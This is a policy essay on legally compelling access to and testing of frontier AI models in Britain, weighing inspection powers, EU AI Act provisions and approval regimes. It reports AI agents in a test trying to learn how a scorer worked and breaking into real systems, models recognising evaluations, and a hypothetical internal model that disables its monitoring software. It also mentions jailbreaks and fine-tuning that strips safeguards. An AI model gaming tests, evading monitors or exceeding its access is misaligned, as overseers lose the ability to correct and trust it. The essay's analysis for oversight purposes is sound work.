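The record only partly fits this model. *Safety first?* (2024), an article from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that three of the four companies that promised AISI early access before the Bletchley summit had failed to provide it for their latest models six months later. A Commons committee raised the same concern that month, according to Wired-Gov. By August 2026, however, Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to Narayan. Developers had let AISI test Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and both models behaved badly in its tests. The table predicts a different outcome for models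 with a high chance of a bad finding.

The likely explanation is that *D* has been small. AISI can't block a release, and developers have repaired many of the weaknesses it found. A developer may even benefit, since skilled attackers test its model for free. If Parliament gave AISI a power to stop a launch but no right of access, a bad finding would cost the developer much more. With *D* at $1 billion and everything else unchanged, the developer in the illustration would refuse access if *p* exceeded 2 percent. An authority that can stop a release therefore needs a right of access as well, or it will probably see less than AISI sees today.

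Another objection is that *R*, the developer's loss from refusing a test, is not fixed. If everyone knows that developers with safe models welcome testing, a refusal looks like an admission that the model is unsafe, so *R* rises just when the developer has something to hide. The objection holds only if outsiders know that the developer refused freely. When Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, some officials suspected that Washington had requested it, so nobody could treat the decision as evidence about the model.

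The White House's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the inequality should also include the consequences for a developer of displeasing its own government. A British fine would have to outweigh those too. Researchers at Oxford had told MPs in July that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026)). Consent did fail in 2026, but the clearest failure probably had more to do with foreign policy than with a developer hiding a dangerous model.

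### Premise 4: testers can tell safe from unsafe well enough to act

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model they have examined, although some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat. This is very strong evidence that testers can find faults, but poor evidence that they can sort models into safe and unsafe, because every model failed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people in industry, academia and civil society and concluded in 2024 that evaluations cannot establish whether a system is safe, for three reasons. Developers can game the tests, for example by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to report. Small changes to a product can override safety features, so results for the tested version may be a poor guide to the one on sale. And safety depends on where and how people use a system, which a laboratory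 can't reproduce. The fuller study that followed, summarised in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, also reviewed the research literature and again found that evaluations are useful, but only alongside other tools.

Models that recognise tests make the problem worse, because they could behave well for the examiner and differently for customers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now well behind the frontier, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. The experiment measured only whether models could tell the difference, not whether they acted on it.

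In the Hugging Face breach, agents tried to get around the test. eWeek reports that OpenAI's models were looking for the benchmark's solutions. METR, an American evaluation organisation, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

How good the tests must be depends on what the authority does with the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator tests 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches six of the 10 and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones. If it banned every flagged model, it would block 19 harmless products to stop six dangerous ones. If it instead demanded records and ran a second round of tests, the mistaken flags would do much less harm. If it certified the 175 models that passed, it would be vouching for four dangerous ones.

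The Ada Lovelace Institute nevertheless wants the strongest power, a legal power to refuse approval. In the same 2024 article it argued that a testing regime means little without one, and in July 2026 it called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions on release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute finds current tests inadequate, but argues that drug regulators got good evidence because they could refuse approval without it, and that the same power would force the development of better tests. That is plausible over a decade, but in the first years the regulator would still be relying on weak tests.

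Compulsion would also directly improve some of the tests. In 2024 testers could usually only send prompts to a model, without seeing its training data, which made unexpected abilities hard to find. Developers have since shown AISI much more by agreement, but they choose how much. A law could also require developers to sell the same version that officials tested.

When tests can't establish whether a model is safe, the outcome depends on who has the legal burden of proof. Most models will go on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, but a model can be kept off the market indefinitely if its developer has to prove safety. AISI told Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If that is right, a developer could not at present prove such a system safe.

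### Premise 5: compulsion would do more good than harm

Legal compulsion could secure access before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when officials and the company disagree about a risk, none of which consent can guarantee. It also has several drawbacks.

Compulsion could make companies less candid. In 2025 OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI internal guidance and less protected versions of its models. A company that expected officials to fine it for what they found would have lawyers read every document first, and would hand over only what the notice demanded. Drug companies work closely with regulators that can reject their drugs, even on what a clinical trial should measure. So compulsion need not end cooperation, but it would probably make it more formal, and testers learn which questions to ask through informal contact. Separating the testers from the officials who impose penalties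 would limit the damage, and the select committee has recommended a regulator separate from AISI.

*Loss of staff.* Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. Many took a pay cut to join, and enforcement would bring them evidence files, appeals and cross-examination, which is not the work they joined to do. However, *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, reports that many AISI staff privately want more government intervention, so a law might encourage some of them to stay. Money may be the greater constraint. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's £66 million, and suggested funding it through fees or levies on industry.

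Developers might launch late, or not at all, in a country that requires testing first. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the AI policy research centre GovAI, found that no publicly released model was delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026, although companies did restrict some specialised models to selected organisations. American export controls then made Anthropic withdraw two models, and GovAI suggests that US security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation. The lack of delays is reassuring about the rules in force at the time, but only mildly reassuring about stricter ones, because Britain had no compulsory testing to deter developers and the five months ended before key transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act took effect in August.

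Delay also creates safety risks. Models that can find software flaws can help defenders fix them, and a hospital waiting for an approved model remains exposed to attackers who use an unapproved one.

*Favouring large firms.* Large companies can afford compliance departments that start-ups can't. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the dominant companies shape the rules to suit themselves (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024)). A threshold can exempt small developers, as California's exempts Mistral and Cohere. Rules for models might also lighten the load on everyone else. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that when only the developer can fix something, such as resistance to jailbreaks,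 it is simpler to ask a few frontier companies once than to have several regulators tackle the same problem in different ways. That holds as long as the threshold stays high. A threshold set by computing power will catch more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, unless somebody raises it.

Every outsider with deep access to a model adds a way someone might steal it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, lists theft, manipulation and weaponisation by adversaries among the dangers that secure access has to guard against. Compulsory access would make the official premises a better target, but the risk already exists because AISI handles versions of models with some guardrails removed.

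Nobody has measured these drawbacks for frontier AI, because hardly any government outside the EU has tried compulsion. It is fairly clear, though, that most of the delay comes from requiring approval before release, and most of the loss of candour from fines based on what testers find. A duty to give access and report incidents would bring the security risk and some paperwork, but would largely avoid the other drawbacks.

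### The British government's case for consent

British governments have accepted large parts of this argument in principle. In early 2024 Sunak's ministers made a case for future "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable general-purpose models (UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*). Labour won the July election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, repeated the aim.

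A bill was being drafted for a time. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that it would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and move AISI out of its department to arm's length from ministers. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, says the government promised a statutory AISI in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's growth strategy for AI.

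By 2025 ministers were defending existing arrangements. In July Clark declined to promise AISI statutory powers, citing that same plan as the reason to regulate most systems at the point of use. In October Lloyd listed the laws that already applied, including data protection, competition and equality legislation. MPs pressed for more, and one warned in a December debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, that the country might never get AI back under control if it did not regulate at the right time.

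Regulation at the point of use has an advantage, since a medical regulator understands a hospital better than any AI specialist does. But it does not address harms that begin before anyone uses the product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test, so there was no hospital or bank involved whose regulator could have stepped in.

The government's other argument is that the state should build its own technical capability first, through AISI, and then regulate quickly where things go wrong, as Narayan told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament. He has also defended the consent-based approach by pointing to its results. In August 2026 he called Britain's early access "really, really unique", as ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* reported, and only the United States shared it. On this view, a law would put at risk an arrangement that already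 works and that few other countries have.

In the same interview he shifted his position slightly, saying he would look at regulation if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time", and he warned against "obsessing only with the mechanism". On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico reported the White House's request the next day, so the trouble over access can't explain the wording unless ministers already knew of it.

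His October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, made the case most fully. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors, in 1833. He concluded that expertise matters as much as legislation. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but the government would not rely on law alone.

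The history supports him more on expertise than on consent. The Factory Act of 1833 empowered those four inspectors to enter any mill while it was working and to make rules that bound its owner. AISI has far more expertise than they had but neither of those powers.

By the end of November the government had changed its language more than its policy. Burnham wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage their risks, and made this one of four principles for the international agreement he hopes to reach in 2027. At home he set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The Budget had added £500 million to a package that covers testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street. None of these measures required developers to submit models for testing. Early in December, according to The Week's *What can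 Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack. By then ministers had said several times that they would legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, but they had not said what event would show that it had.

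## Powers to demand information, access and inspection

A right to look inside a developer's work is the mildest form of compulsion, and it depends less than a ban does on the accuracy of the tests. Regulators in other fields already use six powers of this type. From the least intrusive to the most, they are:

1. *Duty to report*: the company must tell the authority about certain events without waiting for a question.
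2. *Information notice*: the authority makes a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers.
3. *Compelled expert report*: the authority has an outside specialist examine the company, usually at the company's expense.
4. *Compelled testing access*: the company must let officials, or experts they appoint, test the product itself.
5. *Compelled interview*: staff must answer an official's questions.
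6. *Entry*: officials may go into the company's premises and examine what they find.

### Duties to report

A reporting duty takes the state little effort because the company does the work. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and the developer can defend itself in court. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

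A duty to report incidents fails when the company doesn't know what happened. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said in Lisbon in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's activity in Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to come to light. He concluded that mandatory reporting requires monitoring agents while they run.

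Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found three break-ins of its own only by searching old records of more than 140,000 evaluation runs. If each occurred in a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. Besides a right to read the logs, an authority therefore needs the developer to keep them complete and search them.

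The wording of the duty matters too. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the AI Act, which found that neither law adds up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, requires reports of near misses, or provides a way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. The British government has promised to cover near misses in amendments to its cyber security bill.

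### Three British inspectorates

The authority can use the other five powers on its own initiative. Britain has given them to several regulators in quite different forms, and any AI law would probably borrow from one of those forms.

Inspectors of factories and building sites have the broadest powers. Under section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, they may enter premises without a warrant or suspicion of an offence "at any reasonable time", or at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. They can order people to leave a machine undisturbed, take samples and photographs, copy documents, and test or dismantle an article that seems to have caused danger. They can also require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prosecutors can't use those answers against the person who gave them, which makes it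 easier for employees to be frank. The same inspectors can also issue notices and prosecute, according to *Warranted powers of HSE inspectors* (HSE, 2022), a booklet for the Health and Safety Executive's staff.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, mostly works at a distance. The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets it demand any information it needs to exercise its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise them, so it doesn't have to suspect a breach first. With seven days' notice, it can also make a service let officials remotely watch its algorithms work in real time, which is the closest thing in British law to compelled testing access for software.

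Ofcom can also commission a report by a "skilled person" under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, to help it identify a possible failure or understand the risk of one. The service pays the expert. Ofcom can compel interviews only after it has opened an investigation. It can enter business premises on seven days' notice, or with a warrant from a magistrate. The Act also makes it an offence to give Ofcom encrypted information in order to stop it from understanding the contents.

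The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can issue assessment notices under the Data Protection Act 2018. A notice can require an organisation to admit officials, show them documents and equipment, let them observe how it processes personal data, and make staff available for interview.

Part of that power comes from events in March 2018, when the Commissioner wanted to search the London offices of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing Facebook data. The Commissioner had to apply to the High Court for a warrant, and television crews filmed the building for days before officers went in. Parliament was debating the data protection bill at the time, and it used the bill to let the Commissioner demand access at short notice in urgent cases and to make it a crime to destroy evidence that an official has asked for.

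| | Factory inspectors | Ofcom | Information Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the power off | Any purpose within the inspector's field | A need for information; an open investigation for interviews | A decision to check compliance |
| Entry | No notice or warrant | Seven days' notice, or a warrant | Usually after the appeal period; sooner if urgent |
| Testing | May test, dismantle or remove a dangerous article | May watch systems and tests remotely | May observe data processing |
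| Cost of refusal | Up to two years in prison | Up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher; prison in some cases | Up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Challenge | Judicial review, or a defence at trial | Judicial review of a notice; a tribunal appeal against a fine | Tribunal appeal, which normally suspends the notice |

The factory model suits AI testing best, because it lets officials handle the dangerous product themselves. The Commissioner's model is the fairest to the company, since a tribunal can review the notice before anyone complies. But an appeal takes months, and an AI system on sale can reach many millions of people in that time. Ofcom's model falls between the two. Its weakness is that officials depend heavily on information from the company, which may be wrong. Under an earlier law on video platforms,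 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls.

### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU has the only binding powers written for general-purpose models. Under the AI Act as amended to July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's page *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

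The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out when the AI Office may get access to a model to test it. After consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Office may test a model for compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Only the first ground depends on an earlier request for information, so the Office could act on an alert without making one. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Developers that refuse a request for information or access risk a fine of up to 3 percent of annual turnover, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

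Article 92 mentions access through APIs (the interfaces by which one program queries another) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Developers could have disputed the meaning of that phrase for years, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, largely settles it. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Its decision must specify the means of access and the deadline, and may set minimum speeds. The developer must remove any technical limit that materially impedes the evaluation.

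Articles 91 and 92 don't include a right to enter premises or question staff. Employee-level access makes up for some of that, because most of what an inspector would want from an AI company's office is on its network, but it doesn't help if the developer leaves a model off the list it gives to officials. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms, so the EU could have included a similar power here.

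### The first requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it used them within weeks. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also sent separate letters about copyright to more than 30 companies that, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

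Accounts differ on the date and legal force of the letters. Mondaq gives 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. The earlier date fits better, since Euractiv reported the story on 26 August. Mondaq calls the letters legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information".

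In EU practice that title usually means that a company may stay silent but must not give a false answer. Mondaq describes that rule for certain AI systems. But under Article 91 the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", with no exception for silence. Euractiv reports that the Commission would still send a second request before fining anyone for not answering. So the developers had a legal duty to answer in August, but probably risked little by answering late.

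OpenAI and Anthropic did answer, according to Virkkunen, and their answers led to more questions. On 6 November the Commission wrote to both companies again about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen had said that information requests normally come first and that investigations may follow.

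Three months of letters is slow for an industry that released several frontier models in the same period. But the power did produce answers, and it gave the Commission a legal basis for pressing companies about incidents it had read about in the newspapers. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments are ready, it would have to rely on outside experts or the developers' own systems to exercise much of Article 92. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

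### What access to a model means

A law that grants "access to the model" could mean anything from an ordinary customer's account to a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries miss faults they could find with the weights or with records of how the developer built the system. Six levels of access matter in practice.

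| Type of access | What a tester can find | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Harmful answers, jailbreaks, failure rates | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| A version without refusals | What the model knows and can do when asked | Abilities that prompting fails to bring out |
| Fine-tuning (further training by the tester) | Latent abilities, and how cheaply someone could strip out the safeguards | The reasons for the behaviour |
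| Weights | Signs inside the model that it has recognised a test; the strongest attacks | What the developer trained it on |
| Training records | Dangerous data, leaked test questions, total computing power | How staff use the model now |
| Models and logs in internal deployment | What the model does with real tools and staff passwords | Anything the logs leave out |

Even basic access to a model can be too slow to be useful. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations (solving 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.95 for *n*). That would take twelve and a half days on an account that allows 100 conversations an hour, but three hours on one that allows 10,000. The EU's power to set minimum speeds matters because a developer could otherwise frustrate an evaluation, without refusing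 it, by slowing the connection.

Fine-tuning a model shows how well its safeguards would work if someone stole it or the developer published its weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for under 20 cents. That model is long out of date, but the attack is a reason for an inspector to ask for fine-tuning access even if a model refuses every harmful request.

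Access to weights offers the best chance of dealing with models that behave well because they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 representing the idea of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Outside testers can try the same only if they can change the system's state as it runs, and the EU regulation now allows the Commission to demand that access. Rost's doubt about full access still applies, because suppressing one signal doesn't prove that the model has no others.

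Access to internal deployment has the weakest legal basis, but the AI Office is now considering it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. It lists what embedded evaluators might see, including internal-only models, training data, internal deployment logs, incident records and advance notice of new training methods.

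Few inspections would need all six levels of access. A sensible statute would let the inspector request, with reasons, the lowest level that can answer the question, and go up a level if the answer is unclear. The EU regulation similarly requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation.

### Private auditors in place of state inspectors

A legislature without an AI Security Institute can require developers to hire auditors instead. Illinois has taken up this idea in Senate Bill 315, and California in its 2026 auditor laws. Unlike under the voluntary White House accord, a developer subject to a mandate breaks the law if it dismisses its auditor without appointing another.

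Private auditors have practical advantages. American states have few officials who could attack a frontier model, while private firms can pay specialists market rates. An auditor hired in San Francisco can also examine a San Francisco developer without raising the question of one government inspecting another's companies. And several competing audit firms might try more varied methods than a single state laboratory.

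The obvious difficulty with mandated AI audits is that developers would pay their own auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for advising it, and it approved accounts that concealed the company's debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating an oversight board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors would need similar supervision, or developers would choose the most lenient firm.

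Several rules in Europe partly protect the independence of outside experts. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms pay for an annual audit, but they may not use a firm that sold them other services in the previous year, or keep the same firm for more than ten years. When the Commission appoints an expert under Article 92 of the AI Act, it must consider any contract between that expert and any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Ofcom has a useful hybrid arrangement for its skilled persons, in which the company pays but the regulator can choose the expert and define the questions. For embedded evaluators, the AI Office has asked who should grade them, whether individuals should rotate, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their findings.

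Mandated auditors, like those under the accord, would probably be better at checking a developer's procedures than at testing for biological or nuclear weapons risks, because those tests need the state's secret knowledge. The audit report also needs to go to someone who can act on it. If the law sends it only to the company's board, the state avoids the expense of an audit but gets no information from it.

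### Secrets, stolen weights, privilege and accidents

AI developers guard their training methods, and a rival could learn a lot from an inspector's file. British inspection law generally doesn't let companies withhold information from inspectors because it is commercially secret. Instead, it restricts what officials may pass on afterwards, as the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* does for factory inspectors.

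The EU regulation also covers cases where one company's documents become evidence against another. The accused developer's own staff see redacted copies. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions, but must inform the Commission if they go to work for the developer, or for another company in its markets, within three years of the investigation's end. A company that marks a document confidential but fails to justify the claim may lose the protection.

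Model weights are more sensitive than documents because a thief who has them has the whole product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The safest rule is for inspectors to take no copy and to run their tests on the developer's servers or in a sealed facility that both sides have checked. But a developer can watch tests run on its own servers, so it could learn the questions and train its next model to pass them.

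The Commission can require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. That protects the evaluation questions but removes a record that would help investigators trace a theft. An independent log that neither side can alter, and that officials open only after a suspected breach, would be better than either the developer's logging or no logging.

Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, limits what regulators can demand through information notices under the Online Safety Act and document requests under the 1974 Act. Companies can use it to keep an embarrassing investigation from regulators by having lawyers run it. In a 2018 dispute between the Serious Fraud Office and the mining company ENRC, the Court of Appeal held that privilege could cover interview notes from an internal investigation when the company reasonably expected a prosecution.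 The protection is narrower in EU competition cases, where the Court of Justice ruled against Akzo Nobel in 2010 that it does not cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers. Nobody yet knows whether the courts will apply that rule under the AI Act.

Legal privilege does not make existing facts secret, so an inspector can still examine a model, its logs and its test results even if a lawyer has a copy. A legislature can add to the material open to inspection by requiring developers to write up every serious incident for the regulator, since a record required by law is hard to present as private legal advice.

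An inspector's test can also go wrong, as some of AISI's did in July 2026 when agents acted against real systems. The 1974 Act sensibly requires inspectors to consult suitable people about the dangers before they test or dismantle a dangerous article. Following that precedent for AI would mean agreeing the containment with the developer, naming someone who can stop the run, and warning anyone whose systems the agent reaches. Parliament would also have to decide who pays compensation if an inspector's agent breaks into a stranger's server. The EU treaties already make the Union liable for damage that its institutions cause in performing their duties.

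### A worked example: a model used only inside a company

Suppose a developer with a laboratory in London trains a model that it does not plan to sell. The model writes code for the company's engineers, runs experiments overnight and has passwords to the company's servers. An employee tells the authorities that the model has twice disabled the software that monitors it.

No existing British inspectorate covers this case. Factory inspectors deal with health and safety, and Ofcom deals with online services that the public uses. The Information Commissioner could examine how the developer handles personal data, but would have no authority to ask whether the model is safe.

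It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models before release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that some experts therefore thought it did not apply to the summer's break-ins. A Commission official said it does apply to a model that escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Under the Act's preamble, developers' obligations don't apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Both a developer and the Commission could therefore cite the preamble in a dispute.

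California has the most direct rule. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. State officials would see the company's conclusions but have no right to check them.

A British statute could apply to the model, released or not, if Parliament defined the covered models by their training or abilities. The inspector could then use the six powers in order, stopping once the answers were good enough.

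On the first day, the inspector would order the developer to preserve the model, its logs and its monitoring software, much as a factory inspector can order people to leave a machine undisturbed. An information notice sent with the order would require the developer to list, within 14 days, every covered model in use inside the company, the tools and passwords each one has, and the incidents on record.

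Computing records can then help the inspector check whether the list is complete. The open letter to EU leaders also recommended checking developers' claims about computing power. If the company ran 100,000 AI chips for 180 days, it used 432 million chip-hours. If it attributes 250 million to the models on its list and 120 million to serving customers, 62 million remain unexplained. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model. Failed experiments might account for all of it, but the inspector can ask the company to explain that specific amount.

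The inspector would then read the logs from the two nights. If they were incomplete, testers could run the model on the developer's own servers with the same tools, false passwords and no internet access, and see whether it disabled its monitor again. They would want to test the version that staff use, because a cleaned-up copy might behave differently. Interviews with the engineers on duty would help only if the logs and the test disagreed, and the inspector would need to enter the premises only if the developer refused or seemed to be hiding something.

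The developer could appeal at any stage. If an appeal suspended the whole process, as it normally does with an assessment notice, the model might keep running for months before anyone examined it. A tribunal could hear urgent cases within days, and the preservation order could stay in force until the tribunal ruled. That would protect the evidence without forcing the developer to open its systems before a judge had considered its objections.

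If the tests confirmed the employee's account, an inspector with only these powers could write a report urging the company to take the passwords away from the model. The company could disagree and run the model again that night.

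## Approval before release, and orders to change a system

To take the passwords away from the London company's coding model, an official needs a power over the system itself, which a legislature can grant in two ways. Under pre-approval, the law forbids a developer to release a model until an authority approves it. Under a change order, the developer may release the model without approval, and the authority can later issue a binding order to change the model or its safeguards. Pre-approval for public release would not cover the London company's model, which the company never meant to sell, so the law would have to require approval for internal use as well.

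### Who waits, and who has to prove what

Officials need time to examine a model, whether they must approve it before release or can order changes afterwards. The developer loses sales during a pre-release review, while the public carries the risk during a later one because customers are already using the model.

The two powers also place the burden of proof on different parties. An applicant for approval has to persuade the authority, whereas an authority that issues a change order has to show what is wrong, usually a breach of a specific legal duty. While tests remain as weak as they are today, the burden of proof alone will decide many cases.

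From 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after filing evidence of its safety, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declared the file incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until evidence emerged in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. A reviewer with too many files could have allowed the drug onto the market by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold, and required the company to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

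Staffing strongly affects how long approval takes. If developers submit *s* models a month at random intervals, and officials can review *c* a month, a simple queueing formula puts the average time from submission to decision at roughly 1 / (*c* − *s*) months. An authority that could review five models a month would take one month on average if four arrived each month, two months if 4.5 arrived, and five months if 4.8 arrived. If five or more arrived each month, the backlog would grow without limit.

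Those five months delay a product under pre-approval, whereas under a system of change orders customers spend them using a model no official has examined. Pre-approval also gives every company in the queue a reason to lobby for more reviewers. In 1992 American drug companies agreed to pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and typical review times then fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. An understaffed enforcement body inconveniences nobody until something goes wrong, so it may stay understaffed.

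Governments could choose between the designs according to the type of harm. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend testing before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, and prompt response where harm is frequent and spreads fast. On that basis, a regulator would require approval before releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and would order changes to a chatbot that gives bad financial advice. Few governments could do either for frontier models today. The same study assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

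### How regulators approve medicines and aircraft

A company that wants to sell a medicine files evidence on manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days to assess the file, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Regulators approve a medicine for stated uses and can attach conditions. For example, the EU can grant a conditional authorisation on incomplete evidence if patients urgently need the drug. The authorisation lasts a year, and the company has to finish further studies.

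After approval, the company may make minor changes and report them later, but a major change, such as a new use, needs approval first. American law makes a sensible exception for safety, usually letting a company strengthen a label warning as soon as it files the change, without waiting for the FDA's answer.

An aircraft manufacturer first agrees with the regulator on which standards apply and how it will show that the design meets them. If the design has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the regulator writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then files analyses and carries out ground and flight tests. In the United States, an application to certify a large airliner is valid for five years, and a manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer standards. The regulator certifies the design, and each aircraft built to it needs its own certificate.

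Boeing's 737 MAX shows how reassessment after a change can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in 2017 by amending the 737's 1967 certificate. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and during development it more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail in one activation. FAA flight testers knew about the increase, but key certification engineers later told investigators that they had not. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, a common response to a shortage of officials.

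### What carries over to an AI model

Several features of these regimes would suit frontier models. A developer could agree on its tests with the authority in advance, as manufacturers do, which would stop it from running many tests and filing only the favourable ones. The authority could approve a model with conditions, such as limiting its biology functions to vetted laboratories. It could also work to a published deadline, paused only while it waits for the developer to answer questions.

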